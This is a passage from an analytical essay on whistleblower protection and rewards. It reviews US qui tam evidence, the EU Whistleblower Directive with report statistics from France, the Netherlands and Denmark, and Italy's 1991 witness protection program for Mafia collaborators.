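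The regulators overstated the lack of evidence even in 2014, because Dyck and colleagues had already compared health care with other industries. Their claim is much harder to defend now that Dey and colleagues have shown more suits and no clear fall in quality. The regulators were right, however, that most insiders who come forward receive nothing. The evidence on internal reporting is reassuring but not conclusive.

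Britain has since moved toward rewards in other areas. In 2023, its competition authority raised the maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. In November 2025, the tax authority launched a program much closer to the American ones. The program offers informants 15 to 30 percent of the extra tax the authority collects, if their information brings in at least £1.5 million. Neither program covers the financial misconduct that the two regulators police.

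### What happens to people who sue

Most studies of retaliation rely on a few famous cases. Dyck and colleagues could name the employee whistleblower in only about 17 of their cases, and 82 percent of those employees lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. One insider won a $70 million qui tam reward and another won $35 million in each of two cases, but several others said they would not come forward again.

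Dey and colleagues have far more cases. Of the 897 employees who reported internally before suing, 505 (56 percent) said their employer fired them. Dey and colleagues give a figure of 37 percent because they divide by the total number of reprisals, which counts a person twice if the employer harassed and then fired them. About 31 percent of the employees described no retaliation. These figures come from the employees' own complaints, and people who are suing an employer have reason to describe its conduct harshly.

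Many of the insiders seem to recover professionally. Dey and colleagues found 89 of them on a professional networking site. On average, they started a new job about a year after leaving the company they had accused. The new job was as good or better for 52 percent and worse for 10 percent, while 21 percent became self-employed. Eight years after the suit, 58 percent had a job at least as good as the old one. But people whose careers have collapsed are less likely to keep a public profile, so these figures probably overstate how well insiders recover.

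Dey and colleagues matched 86 of these insiders with coworkers of similar age and position. They could not see salaries, so they used the median income of the neighborhood where each person lived. The insiders' neighborhoods had incomes 7.3 percent lower than their coworkers' after one year and 8.6 percent lower over ten years, a difference of about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. Their risk of a court judgment or lien for unpaid debts also rose by 7.7 percentage points in the first year and by about 2 points over longer periods. Rates of bankruptcy, divorce and criminal records did not change noticeably.

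The neighborhood measure probably understates the loss. It shows no loss for an accountant who loses half her salary but stays in the same house, or for someone who lives on savings through a year of unemployment. The true average could be considerably more than $6,500.

Dey and colleagues compare this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000 and conclude that the reward seems to compensate insiders. They get that figure by multiplying an 18.5 percent chance of a settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20 percent share for the insider. But the $3.8 million average already includes districts and years with no settlement, so the calculation adjusts for failed suits twice. All 5,138 suits brought in $18.3 billion, and a 20 percent share of that would be about $710,000 per suit, five times their estimate.

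Even the corrected average is a poor guide for someone deciding whether to sue, because a few huge settlements account for most of the money. In Leder-Luis's health care records, only 36 percent of suits recovered anything, and the median reward was $250,000 before legal fees. Insiders who won waited about four years for their money, according to Dey and colleagues. A loss of $6,500 a year adds up to $130,000 over 20 years, which the median winner could cover. The program compensates insiders as a group, but most people who sue bear the loss and receive nothing.

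These losses also come only from people who decided that suing was worth the risk. Dyck and colleagues warn that insiders who expect to lose more are more likely to stay silent, so the average loss among those who sue should be smaller than the loss that keeps others from coming forward.

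## Legal protection without rewards

A government that won't pay insiders can still try to reduce what they lose by reporting. The EU Whistleblower Directive does this in 27 countries without requiring rewards, so it ought to show whether protection alone brings people forward. In the United States, the comparison of frauds before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act found no clear effect of protection, but it rested on a handful of cases. Europe now has thousands of reports, but the best evidence comes from a study of American unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job for any reason.

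### How the Directive works in practice

An insider qualifies for protection if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that the Directive covers it. The covered areas include public procurement, financial services, product safety, the environment and data protection. Insiders who go public qualify only if earlier reports led to no action or the breach poses an imminent danger to the public. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, describes the rules in detail in its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026).

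In an internal channel under Danish law, the employer appoints an impartial person or department, accepts reports in writing or orally, meets the insider on request, and keeps the insider's identity from unauthorized staff. This confidentiality helps less in a small team, where a manager can often guess who knew. In a 2024 survey of Dutch employers, 10 percent had no reporting procedure, 74 percent had one and 16 percent didn't know whether they had one, according to Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch whistleblowing authority.

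Many employees first mention a problem to their manager without calling it a report. The Huis voor Klokkenluiders has found that managers sometimes do nothing, and that reprisals can begin before the employee reaches a formal channel. Most national laws give these employees little help. *Raising the Floor*, a 2026 study by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that campaigns for whistleblowers, found that most member states protect disclosures that are part of a person's job only if they go through prescribed channels. An auditor or safety engineer who reports problems every week may therefore have no protection.

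External authorities that receive reports vary even more. *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower’s reports* (2025), a survey by NEIWA, the network of European whistleblowing authorities, found that 16 of 28 authorities could both receive and investigate reports. Most of the others gave advice or passed reports on. Twenty said their law explicitly allowed anonymous reports, and four said it forbade them. More than 80 percent of reports were anonymous in Greece and Sweden, but less than 20 percent were in France and the Netherlands. Only nine authorities could say how often anonymous reports led to an investigation. Among these nine, investigations were much more common where the authority could write back to the sender.

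If an insider sues over retaliation, the employer has to prove that the harm was unrelated to the report. This reversed burden of proof matters because the employer holds most of the evidence about why it dismissed someone. The Dutch Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that the rule applies in the Netherlands.

The rule is weaker than it looks in several other countries. According to Government Accountability Project, some national laws let an employer win by citing a "justified reason" for the dismissal, even if the employer found that reason in an investigation it opened because of the report. For example, an employer could respond to a report of fraud by auditing the insider's expenses, then dismiss the insider over a wrongly claimed taxi fare.

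Legal protection can also come too late. In its submission to the European Commission's review of the Directive, NEIWA (2026) points to the gap between an employer's retaliation and a judge's intervention. Many authorities have no power to suspend a dismissal in the meantime. An insider with two months' savings may have to accept a poor settlement long before a court considers who bears the burden of proof.

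Protection can work when the evidence is strong and the authority acts. *La protection des lanceurs d'alerte en France* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, includes an anonymous interview with a compliance officer at a multinational who found false invoices, fictitious middlemen and suitcases of cash for bribes while auditing its business in Asia. When warnings to the executive committee changed nothing, the officer went to the financial prosecutor with the help of two nonprofits, and the case ended in a settlement. The officer credits legal whistleblower status, but also the thousands of documents that supported the report and the criminal investigation, which made it harder for the company to treat the matter as an internal dispute.

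French law defines a whistleblower as someone who reports "without direct financial consideration," so a French insider who accepts a payment for information could lose legal protection.

Governments can also weaken the bodies that are supposed to protect insiders. Slovakia's government moved to abolish its whistleblower protection office, which would have removed the office's leadership early. It abandoned the plan only after the EU took enforcement action and a court suspended the plan, according to Whistleblowing Monitor. An insider deciding whether to report would have had good reason to wonder whether the office would still exist a year later.

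### Report counts in France, the Netherlands and Denmark

Reports to authorities have risen quickly. The table combines figures from the Défenseur des droits, the Huis voor Klokkenluiders and GRIP's *Denmark’s National Whistleblower Scheme sees record number of reports during 2025*. The Dutch and Danish figures for 2024 are estimates calculated from the published growth rates.

| Body | What it counts | Earlier year | 2025 |
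|---|---|---|---|
| Défenseur des droits, France | Requests for guidance or protection | 89 (2021) | 929 |
| External authorities, France | All requests received as possible whistleblowing | 4,629 (2024) | 10,505 |
| Huis voor Klokkenluiders, Netherlands | Requests for advice about suspected misconduct | About 465 (2024) | 697 |
| National Whistleblower Scheme, Denmark | Reports | About 187 (2024) | 282 |

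Only the first row compares a year before the new law with a year after it. France already had a whistleblower law and strengthened it in 2022 to comply with the Directive. The ombudsman received between 61 and 89 requests a year from 2017 to 2021, then 134 in 2022, 306 in 2023, 519 in 2024 and 929 in 2025.

An increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but stronger protection may not have caused most of it. The rules stayed the same after 2022, yet requests rose by 79 percent in 2025. People were probably still learning that the law existed. The ombudsman attributes part of the rise to greater public awareness, according to Modern Ghana's *Whistleblowing is on the rise in France*. The reform also expanded the ombudsman's role, so some people may have come for new services. And because the ombudsman helps people who suffer reprisals, more requests could mean that retaliation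 had become more common.

The other French authorities, such as the financial regulator and the medical council, provide better evidence about quality. Requests to them more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, but the number of investigations they opened rose only from 1,198 to 1,228. They opened about 26 investigations per 100 requests in 2024 and about 12 in 2025.

Part of the explanation is that many requests had nothing to do with whistleblowing. Savers asked the financial regulator about investments, and patients complained to the medical council about their treatment. But the busier authorities handled about 40 percent of requests under their whistleblowing procedure in both years, so the number that passed this initial screening also more than doubled. Either these reports were weaker on average than the previous year's, or the authorities couldn't investigate any more cases. The Défenseur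 des droits says the authorities' resources had grown little or not at all, so lack of capacity is plausible. One sign that the number of serious reports also grew is that referrals to prosecutors rose from 25 to 53.

These figures are rough. Some authorities count every request as a report, while others count only those that meet the legal definition, and they define an investigation differently. The Défenseur des droits warns against comparing authorities. Comparing the same authorities over time is safer. The ten that were busiest in 2023 received 1,349 requests that year, 3,287 in 2024 and 7,460 in 2025.

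The Dutch figures also show many requests and few confirmed cases. Of the 697 people who asked the Huis voor Klokkenluiders for advice in 2025, many complained of bullying or a culture of fear at work. The authority classed only 41 new cases as suspected misconduct under the law that year and completed one investigation. It argues that the low number partly reflects problems it solved early. For instance, a school employee had complained in vain that a chemistry classroom broke fire safety rules, and the school complied once the authority called. Resolving such a case prevents harm but does not add to the count of proven violations.

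The new Dutch law took effect in 2023, and Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024) reports that requests for information, advice and investigation rose considerably from 2022. Many of the requests for information were about the law, for instance from organizations that now had to set up a reporting channel. Those requests show that employers noticed the law, but not whether employees felt safer.

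Whistleblowing cases reported to Danish public bodies have risen every year since 2022, but the bodies reject about 60 percent, usually because the law doesn't cover the matter or the person. A rejected report may still be accurate, such as a complaint about the person's own contract. These figures come from Whistleblowing Monitor's *New Annual Report on Whistleblowing in Denmark*, which summarizes data that the Danish branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, collected from the public bodies.

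### Separating protection from publicity

Denmark's experience also hints that publicity may increase reporting. Its national scheme opened when the law took effect in December 2021. In 2023 the scheme changed its branding, explained more clearly what people could report, and advertised in three trade journals. Reports rose sharply in 2024, which the authority attributes to greater awareness, according to the EESC. Nothing in this account suggests that insiders had become safer.

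Internal reports have also risen in places that the Directive doesn't cover. NAVEX, a company that sells reporting systems, found that the median number of internal reports per 100 employees rose over four years in all four world regions it studied, including North America. If reports would have risen in Europe without the Directive, comparing the years before and after it exaggerates its effect. European organizations received fewer reports and took a median of 69 days to close a case, compared with 19 in North America. Investigators substantiated between 45 and 48 percent of cases in every region. These data come from NAVEX's customers, who are not typical employers because they chose to buy a reporting system.

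The countries' different start dates could provide a much better test. Only Malta, Portugal and Sweden had notified the Commission of complete laws by the December 2021 deadline, according to the EESC. Most countries followed in 2023, and Estonia and Poland finished in 2024. A researcher could compare how reports changed in countries that had just adopted a law and in countries that hadn't yet, much as Dey and colleagues compared court districts. Countries could also give employers with 50 to 249 workers until December 2023 to set up internal channels. Where they did, a researcher could compare these employers with slightly larger ones in the same country, which would face the same news and courts.

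Both comparisons need counts from before the law, and in many countries the authority that does the counting didn't exist then. NEIWA says many member states send the Commission incomplete figures that often aren't comparable. A government that adopts the law three years late may also care less about enforcing it, so its insiders would have less reason to report even with identical rules. The number of court cases over retaliation might be a better outcome to study, because courts kept records long before the Directive.

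### The evaluations of 2026

The evaluations published in 2026 rely on legal analysis, interviews and expert opinion, so none of them estimates how many people the Directive led to come forward. They are more useful for identifying which protections are missing.

Rebegea and Terracol (2026) wrote *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* for Transparency International and the Whistleblowing International Network, an association of groups that support whistleblowers. They drew on court cases and contributions from 19 national experts, according to a summary by Nowers (2026), *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*. They found that insiders rarely get their jobs back and that compensation is often slow or capped. Penalties for breaking the law range from €15 to €1 million, and authorities rarely impose them. They also found that authorities were processing few formally recognized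 reports. This is compatible with the surge in France, because most people who contact an authority don't meet the legal definition of a whistleblower.

The Government Accountability Project scored each country's law against 20 standards. Scores averaged 14.2 and ranged from 10 to 18. The laws did best on who is protected and which reprisals are illegal, and worst on whether an insider can win a case and recover what they lost. Five countries, and Belgium in its public sector, protect people only from the moment they report, so an employer there could dismiss someone for gathering evidence before reporting.

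A country can score below 20 without breaking EU law, because some of the standards go further than the Directive. Nowers notes that the Directive itself scored 16.5 out of 20 on international best practice. Transparency International's *EU Whistleblower Protection* applies a narrower test and finds that 25 of the 27 countries don't meet the Directive's minimum requirements in at least one of four areas. The groups behind these studies campaign for stronger laws, but the Commission reached similar conclusions in its own 2024 review of the national laws. By April 2026, it had taken countries to court for adopting their laws late, but not over what the laws contain.

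The VoiceGuard project studied what it is like to use these laws by interviewing 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, such as lawyers and psychologists, in six countries. Nowers reports that many described internal channels as "compliance theatre," in which reports disappear and the organization tries to discredit the person who made them. In Luxembourg, 60 percent of respondents felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5 percent in the other five countries. This could mean that the same Directive works well with better institutions, but the study included so few whistleblowers that the difference may depend on a handful of people.

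For *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, the EESC consulted 84 organizations, most of them during visits to Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania. Its conclusions are milder than those of the campaign groups, perhaps because employers' groups and public authorities took part in the consultation. It calls the new laws an important step forward in general, but finds that fear of retaliation, long procedures and uneven protection still undermine confidence. It also says that small firms often lack the money and expertise to run an internal channel, and suggests that several firms could share one. Most of the people consulted were not speaking as insiders themselves.

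The Commission must also evaluate the Directive. Its public consultation had just closed when Nowers wrote in April 2026, and she expected the final report by the end of the year. The evaluation could lead to a revision, but supporters of whistleblowers disagree about whether that would help. NEIWA wants amendments, but in *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers*, Transparency International opposes reopening the Directive because it thinks the main faults lie in national laws and fears that a revision could weaken existing rights.

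Which of them is right depends on the fault. The Directive already reverses the burden of proof, so the Commission could take a country to court for weakening that rule. But the Directive makes financial and psychological support for insiders optional (countries "may" provide it), so a country that offers neither still complies, and only an amendment could change that.

### When losing a job costs less

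An insider who expects to be out of work for months may care more about paying the rent than about winning a lawsuit in three years. Higher unemployment benefits reduce the income that insider would lose. In *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied how large increases in these benefits, which each US state sets for itself, affected employees' safety complaints to the workplace safety regulator. Legislators don't usually raise benefits to encourage people to report violations, so the increases serve as a natural experiment.

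Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and would need 20 weeks to find another job. With unemployment benefits of $400 a week, being fired costs the worker $12,000. If the state raises benefits to $500 a week, the loss falls to $10,000. In the earlier model of the innocent insider, this reduces the retaliation loss and leaves conscience and the expected reward unchanged, so some workers who were close to the threshold should report.

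Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that after benefits rose, regulators received more safety complaints about individual workplaces, uncovered more violations and imposed more penalties. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, which the researchers identified by weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring.

The last result makes other explanations less convincing. States might raise benefits in hard times, when firms might also neglect safety. Workers with better benefits might take less care and have more accidents. Either could increase complaints, but neither easily explains why the increase would be concentrated in the firms where employees had most to fear. But firms with weak controls may also have more hazards to report, so this evidence isn't decisive.

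The rise in violations and penalties suggests that many of the additional complaints were true, but it doesn't show that they were as accurate, on average, as earlier ones. Inspectors who visit more workplaces will find more violations, even if they find them on a smaller share of visits. This may matter little to the public, since the inspectors did find more hazards.

Unemployment insurance also avoids a problem that appeared in the Hamburg experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, where employees invented violations because any report protected them from dismissal. Workers who lose their jobs get the same benefit whether or not they complained, so they gain nothing from a false complaint. They also don't have to prove retaliation, and the money arrives when they need it most. The drawback is cost, because a state that raises benefits for everyone pays mostly for people who never knew of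 a violation.

A fund that supports only whistleblowers would be much cheaper, but it would again give people a reason to report falsely. Some European countries already offer financial support funded by fines, and NEIWA says the response has been positive. Requiring some initial evidence before the first payment would reduce the temptation to lie.

The study is the strongest evidence here that protection can bring people forward without a reward, but it covers an unusual kind of violation. Workers who complain about a dangerous machine may be protecting themselves, whereas an accountant who reports fraud usually gains nothing from stopping it. Benefits also have a ceiling, so an increase matters much less to a well-paid professional than to a warehouse worker. They replace wages only for a limited time, and they don't protect anyone from being shut out of an industry, prosecuted or attacked.

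### Why employees stay silent

In a 2017 Eurobarometer, the EU's public opinion survey, 5 percent of Europeans said they had experienced or witnessed corruption, and 81 percent of those had not reported it. The European Economic and Social Committee attributes their silence mainly to fear of retaliation. In a public consultation the same year, 85 percent of respondents thought that workers rarely or very rarely report threats to the public, because they fear the legal and financial consequences.

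Both figures are weak evidence about insiders. The Eurobarometer sample includes people who had to pay a bribe to an official, and they had no reason to fear their employer. Respondents to the public consultation chose to take part, and the question asked them to guess other people's reasons. Of the people who sought advice from the Huis voor Klokkenluiders about suspected misconduct, 88 percent said they had suffered some form of reprisal, which is more direct evidence that the fear is realistic. But people who reported without trouble had less need for advice, so the rate among all Dutch insiders is probably lower.

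Fear is only one reason employees stay silent. According to Heese and Leonelli (2025) in *The Effects of Regulators’ Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, employees also often don't know that a regulator's program exists, and they doubt that the regulator will investigate. NEIWA lists nearly the same obstacles in Europe, where employees are often unaware of the channels, fear subtle retaliation and expect little from the follow-up. A study described in BTA's *Comparative Study Finds Whistleblower Protection Is Weak in Bulgaria and Romania* found that Bulgaria and Romania were among the countries with the most citizens who don't know where to report corruption, and that fear of retaliation there was above the EU average.

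Asking people is not a reliable way to separate these reasons. Someone who is afraid may say that reporting is pointless because that sounds less cowardly, and someone who never seriously considered reporting may mention fear because it is the most respectable excuse. Changes in people's circumstances are more informative. The increases in unemployment benefits made reporting less frightening without making regulators more likely to act, and complaints rose. In Fiorin's Afghan experiment, unpaid reporting rose when the ministry might act on it, even though such action could also expose employees to more anger. Both fear and futility therefore keep people silent, though the two studies are too different to show which matters more.

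The distinction matters because legal protection addresses only the fear. In a hypothetical group of 100 employees who know of a violation, 60 know where to report it, half of those feel safe enough, and half of those who feel safe expect the authority to act, so 15 report. If a new law makes 90 percent feel safe, 27 report. But if the authority can't keep up and employees learn that it ignores most reports, the share who expect it to act might fall from 50 to 20 percent. Only 11 would then report, fewer than before the law. France has not reached that point, since requests were still rising in 2025. But its authorities opened almost the same number of investigations as the year before, and most of the people who wrote to them will have seen no investigation.

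## Italy's 1991 law on Mafia collaborators

Legal protection and unemployment benefits can help people who might lose a job, but people who testify against the Mafia risk being killed or having their children killed. Since 1991, Italy has moved these witnesses and their families to secret addresses and shortened the sentences of those who are criminals themselves. Thousands of people have lived under this arrangement, so it is the closest thing to a large test of relocation.

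### Trials before the law

Before the 1980s, Italian prosecutors had almost no insiders to call as witnesses, and they usually lost. Acconcia and colleagues describe a trial in the late 1960s in which the court convicted ten of the 114 people charged over a war between Mafia families. Sixty-four men from the town of Corleone stood trial in 1969 over a feud that had killed more than fifty people. The judge and jury acquitted all of them after someone tampered with the evidence and the court received a letter threatening to butcher the judge, the jurors and their families if they convicted anyone.

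The few who did talk got little in return. Leonardo Vitale described the Sicilian Mafia to the police in 1973, but the authorities largely dismissed him as insane. The Mafia murdered him in 1984, a few months after his release.

That same year Tommaso Buscetta, whose side had lost a war between Sicilian clans, began talking to the judge Giovanni Falcone. He explained that the Sicilian Mafia, or Cosa Nostra, was a single hierarchy under a commission of bosses. Prosecutors could therefore hold the bosses responsible for murders that others had carried out. Buscetta and Salvatore Contorno supplied most of the crucial evidence for the "maxi-trial" in Palermo, and in December 1987 the court convicted 360 of the 474 defendants. Buscetta also testified in the United States, which let him live there under a new identity.

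The greatest success against the Mafia came from men who spoke before Italy had a program for collaborators. But Buscetta and Contorno wanted revenge on the clans that had defeated them, and few others followed their example. The case for the 1991 law was that it might persuade insiders without such a strong motive to speak.

### How many came forward

According to Acconcia and colleagues, over a thousand mafiosi agreed to cooperate between the law taking effect and 2009. They found no detailed figures for the 1990s, and their yearly counts of new collaborators begin only in 2000. There was clearly a surge, but these figures don't show exactly when it began, and the timing is very important for working out what caused it.

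Convictions for Mafia membership give a rough idea of the timing. They averaged about 145 a year from 1982 to 1991, 326 from 1992 to 1996, and 474 from 1997 to 2001. Over the same periods, they rose in Sicily from 23 a year to 136 and then 243. In Campania, the home of the Camorra, they fell from 97 a year to 66 and then rose to 84, although the Camorra later had more former members under protection than any other group.

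More recent numbers are much better. According to the Italian Ministry of the Interior's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2022), the protected population was smallest between 2006 and 2008 and peaked in 2016. The table below adds figures from the 2024 and 2025 editions.

| Year | Collaborators at year's end | Innocent witnesses at year's end | Relatives at year's end | Collaborators provisionally admitted | Collaborators whose protection ended |
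|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 949 | 56 | 3,750 | 83 | Not given |
| 2022 | 891 | 57 | 3,489 | 53 | 88 |
| 2023 | 793 | 55 | 2,748 | 50 | 152 |
| 2024 | 707 | 54 | 2,329 | 71 | 207 |

The number of protected collaborators fell by a quarter in three years, mostly because collaborators left the program. From 2022 to 2024 the commission that runs it admitted 174 collaborators and ended protection for 447, usually because their trials were over or the danger had passed. It also expelled 136 of them for breaking the rules. More new collaborators entered in 2024 than in either of the two previous years.

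New cases have probably still declined somewhat. Prosecutors asked the commission to protect 125 collaborators in 2019, 75 in 2020 and 84 in 2021. The pandemic may have slowed investigations, and the commission had also decided to select people more strictly. There may also have been fewer mafiosi left to arrest.

Collaborators still testify often. In 2024 the protection service arranged for them to do so 4,674 times, more often by video than in person.

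### What the state offers now

Parliament tightened the program in 2001, after a decade of complaints that it was too generous. The new law set the six-month deadline for telling everything and separated protection from leniency, so that a collaborator can receive one without the other. A collaborator must now serve at least a quarter of the sentence, or ten years of a life sentence, before qualifying for early release. The law also created three levels of protection. Local police handle the lowest level, and only people at the highest can move to a secret location or change their identity.

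Few people get a permanent new identity. The commission authorized 17 name changes in 2024. Most people instead use cover documents, which are genuine identity cards and driving licenses in a false name, and must return them when they leave the program.

Protection is temporary, and people who leave the program can receive a lump sum to start again. The sum normally equals two years of their monthly allowance. A collaborator with a concrete plan, such as buying a home or opening a shop, can get up to five years' worth, and an innocent witness can get up to ten.

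The 2018 law extended the benefits for innocent witnesses. They can stay at home under guard, and 23 of the 54 were doing so at the end of 2024. The state can compensate witnesses for lost earnings and buy a house that a relocated witness can no longer use. Witnesses can also apply for reserved jobs in public administration, though only 29 had received one by the end of 2024.

The service spent €57.7 million in 2024, mostly on rent, allowances and lump sums. That comes to about €17,000 per protected person, apparently excluding the pay of the police who guard them.

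### Three tests of the law

The most striking evidence that the law worked is that Mafia murders fell from 719 in 1991 to 119 in 2007. Acconcia and colleagues studied murders because, unlike most other crimes, they nearly always come to light. The Mafia sometimes destroys its victims' bodies, but there is no obvious reason why it would have done so more often after 1991. Murders fell in all four provinces with the most Mafia killings. Meanwhile, bank robberies, most kinds of kidnapping, and murders in regions with little Mafia violence rose during the 1990s.

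National murder totals make the law look less effective. There were roughly half as many Mafia murders as other murders in 1991, and a fifth as many in 2007. This implies that other murders fell almost 60 percent, from about 1,440 to about 600. If Mafia murders had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 300 in 2007, not 119. By this comparison, less than a third of the fall in Mafia murders was specific to the Mafia. That share is probably too low, because some of the "other" murders were Mafia killings that the police could not attribute with certainty.

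The starting year also makes the law look more effective than it was. Mafia murders peak during wars between clans, and a war in Reggio Calabria that had killed hundreds of people ended in 1991. Some of the fall in murders would have happened without the law.

Collaborators talk to prosecutors, who can then open cases that the police never reported. Acconcia and colleagues therefore also divided the number of Mafia association cases that prosecutors brought by the number that the police reported, for each province from 1993 to 2005. In Sicily, Calabria, Campania and Puglia, this ratio rose by 0.116 a year. At that rate, a province that began with one prosecution per police report would have had about 2.4 twelve years later. In those regions, the ratio for ordinary criminal association, a similar offense that does not qualify for the special leniency, rose a quarter as fast, by 0.029 a year.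 Elsewhere in Italy, neither ratio showed a clear trend.

The gap is what we would expect if collaborators were giving prosecutors new cases. But the provincial figures start two years after the law, so we can't use them to check whether the two ratios were already diverging before it. National figures go back to 1988 and show a jump in the Mafia ratio in 1992, but other events that year could also explain the jump.

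The third test is whether mafiosi are less willing to talk when they expect an acquittal, as the model of the soldier's choice predicts. Acconcia and colleagues followed individual court districts from 2000 to 2007. In the ten districts with the most serious Mafia problem, when the share of Mafia defendants who won acquittal rose by 10 percentage points, about one fewer collaborator entered the program from that district. Testimony also affects later acquittals, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of acquittals on testimony. When the researchers tried to correct for this, the estimate grew to about three fewer but became much less precise. Across all 17 districts with enough cases, the effect was small and could have been due to chance.

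This is decent evidence that mafiosi consider their chances in court, and it suggests that offers to insiders work better where courts are effective. It cannot show how much leniency or relocation matters, because Italy did not change the size of the sentence reduction in those years and the researchers had no measure of how safe collaborators felt.

In a 2014 article, Acconcia and colleagues write that the program "appears to have strengthened deterrence and enhanced prosecution" and that evidence on how such programs perform is still quite limited.

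### What else changed in 1991 and 1992

The law was one of several setbacks for the Mafia within about two years. In late 1991, Italy set up specialized anti-Mafia prosecutors' offices and a national office to coordinate them. In January 1992, the highest court confirmed the maxi-trial verdicts. Prospect's *Has the mafia surrendered?* calls this a colossal blow to the prestige of Cosa Nostra's leaders. Bosses had been used to having convictions overturned on appeal.

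Cosa Nostra responded by murdering Falcone in May 1992 and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in July. Popham (2009), in *Magistrates' murders backfired on Mob*, calls these killings the great watershed in relations between Cosa Nostra and the Italian state, which until then had mostly accommodated it. The government sent soldiers to Sicily and began holding Mafia prisoners in near isolation under a regime known as 41-bis. In January 1993 the police arrested Totò Riina, the head of Cosa Nostra, who had been in hiding for more than twenty years.

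Each of these changes could have produced more collaborators. A mafioso has more reason to talk if he expects the courts to uphold his conviction and expects to serve his sentence in isolation. The specialized offices could also explain why prosecutors opened more cases on their own initiative. Because the new offices and the harsher prison regime were aimed mainly at the Mafia, comparing Mafia crimes with ordinary ones does not remove their effects.

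The 1991 law and the harsher treatment of prisoners most likely strengthened each other. Isolation gives a prisoner a reason to want a deal, but the state has to offer one, and few prisoners would accept a deal that left their families unprotected from the clan. Italy's experience is good evidence that the whole package brought mafiosi forward, but it doesn't show how many would have come forward for relocation alone.

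### Who talks and who doesn't

Collaborators rarely came forward before they were under investigation, which makes sense. A man with a criminal income and no immediate prospect of prison would be giving up that income and his home to avoid a punishment that might never come. Until the police had a suspect, therefore, the program did little to uncover crimes they didn't know about. But a suspect who talked could reveal many other crimes and name many other people.

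The best-known bosses mostly refused. Acconcia and colleagues list Riina, Bernardo Provenzano, Luciano Liggio, Raffaele Cutolo and Francesco Schiavone, several of whom faced more than one life sentence. The bosses said they were protecting their status as men of honor. Practical reasons may also explain their refusal. A boss has nobody above him to inform on, he may still control money and men from prison, and he has often committed so many murders that even a reduced sentence would last most of his remaining life. Schiavone started cooperating in 2024, after about 26 years in prison, but prosecutors ended the arrangement within months.

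Some leaders cooperated. In 1992 Pasquale Galasso gave information that was crucial to the arrest of his Camorra boss, Carmine Alfieri, who later became an informant himself.

The 'Ndrangheta is the usual example of a group in which the law persuaded few members to collaborate, because those who talk often have to accuse their fathers or brothers. At the end of 2008, only about 100 of the 833 protected collaborators had informed on the 'Ndrangheta, compared with 294 on the Camorra and 239 on the Sicilian Mafia.

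Those figures don't account for how many members of each group were convicted, though. From 1982 to 2001, courts in Calabria convicted only 547 people of Mafia membership, compared with 2,124 in Sicily. For every 100 convictions, there were about 18 collaborators from the 'Ndrangheta in 2008, 17 from the Camorra and 11 from the Sicilian Mafia. By this measure, the 'Ndrangheta looks no more loyal than the others. But the measure is also flawed, because a group whose members stay silent will have few convictions too. To compare the groups fairly, we would need to know how many members each had and how many of them had faced a serious charge.

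Members of the 'Ndrangheta have also become more willing to talk over time. The group had 126 collaborators at the end of 2024, about a quarter more than in 2008, while the total for all groups fell by 15 percent. Until 2014, prosecutors in Reggio Calabria, the heart of its territory, had proposed two or three people a year for protection. According to the Italian Ministry of the Interior, 63 percent of the collaborators they had under protection in 2021 dated from the previous six years. Family ties evidently make people slower to talk without preventing it altogether.

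### People who committed no crime

Innocent witnesses are a better test than collaborators of what relocation can achieve by itself, because they have no sentence to reduce. Many more people must have seen Mafia crimes or paid extortion money than ever belonged to a clan, yet very few innocent witnesses enter the program. At the end of 2024 there were 13 collaborators for every innocent witness, and the commission provisionally admitted 71 collaborators and eight witnesses that year.

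One reason is that a shopkeeper who testifies gives up a business, a home and friends for an apartment in another city, whereas a collaborator who moves into one would often otherwise be in prison.

Better terms have not visibly changed this. Italy was protecting 52 innocent witnesses in June 2019, about a year and a half after the new law, and 54 at the end of 2024. New admissions were four or five a year from 2021 to 2023, then rose to eight. The law may have had no effect, or few witnesses may have believed in it. According to the Italian Ministry of the Interior, several regulations needed to implement it were still unfinished almost seven years after it passed.

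The count also excludes people who testify with only ordinary police protection, or with none. Some of them may have been willing to speak partly because they knew the state could move them if the danger grew. So 54 is a poor measure of how many innocent people testify against the Mafia, though it shows that few are willing to go into hiding to do so.

### Reprisals against relatives

The Mafia has often punished collaborators by attacking people close to them. Francesco Marino Mannoia was the first important informant from the winning side of the Sicilian Mafia war. In November 1989, soon after he began to talk, gunmen killed his mother, sister and aunt.

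The 1991 law did not end this. In 1993 Santino Di Matteo confessed to taking part in Falcone's murder. Men dressed as police officers then kidnapped his 12-year-old son, Giuseppe, by telling him they were taking him to see his father. They held Giuseppe for more than two years to make his father retract the confession, and strangled the boy in January 1996.

These cases explain why the program protects so many people who have no evidence to give. In 2024 it protected three relatives for every collaborator, and 922 of all the people it protected were children. Even so, the state cannot move all of a collaborator's relatives, because some refuse to go and others side with the clan.

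Relocation is not always enough to keep people safe. On Christmas Day 2018, gunmen killed Marcello Bruzzese in the Adriatic town of Pesaro, where he was living under protection because his brother had informed on the 'Ndrangheta years before. Italian newspapers reported that his real surname was on the doorbell.

The American program has a better published safety record, but it provides no better evidence on whether relocation brings people forward. The US Marshals Service has relocated more than 19,000 witnesses and relatives since 1971, and most of the witnesses were criminals. By the agency's own account, nobody who followed its rules has been killed under its active protection, but this excludes people who broke the rules or left. The record suggests that a determined state can keep relocated people alive for decades. Congress created the program for the whole country at once in 1970,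 so there is no comparison group for measuring whether it brought more people forward.

### The false testimony of Vincenzo Scarantino

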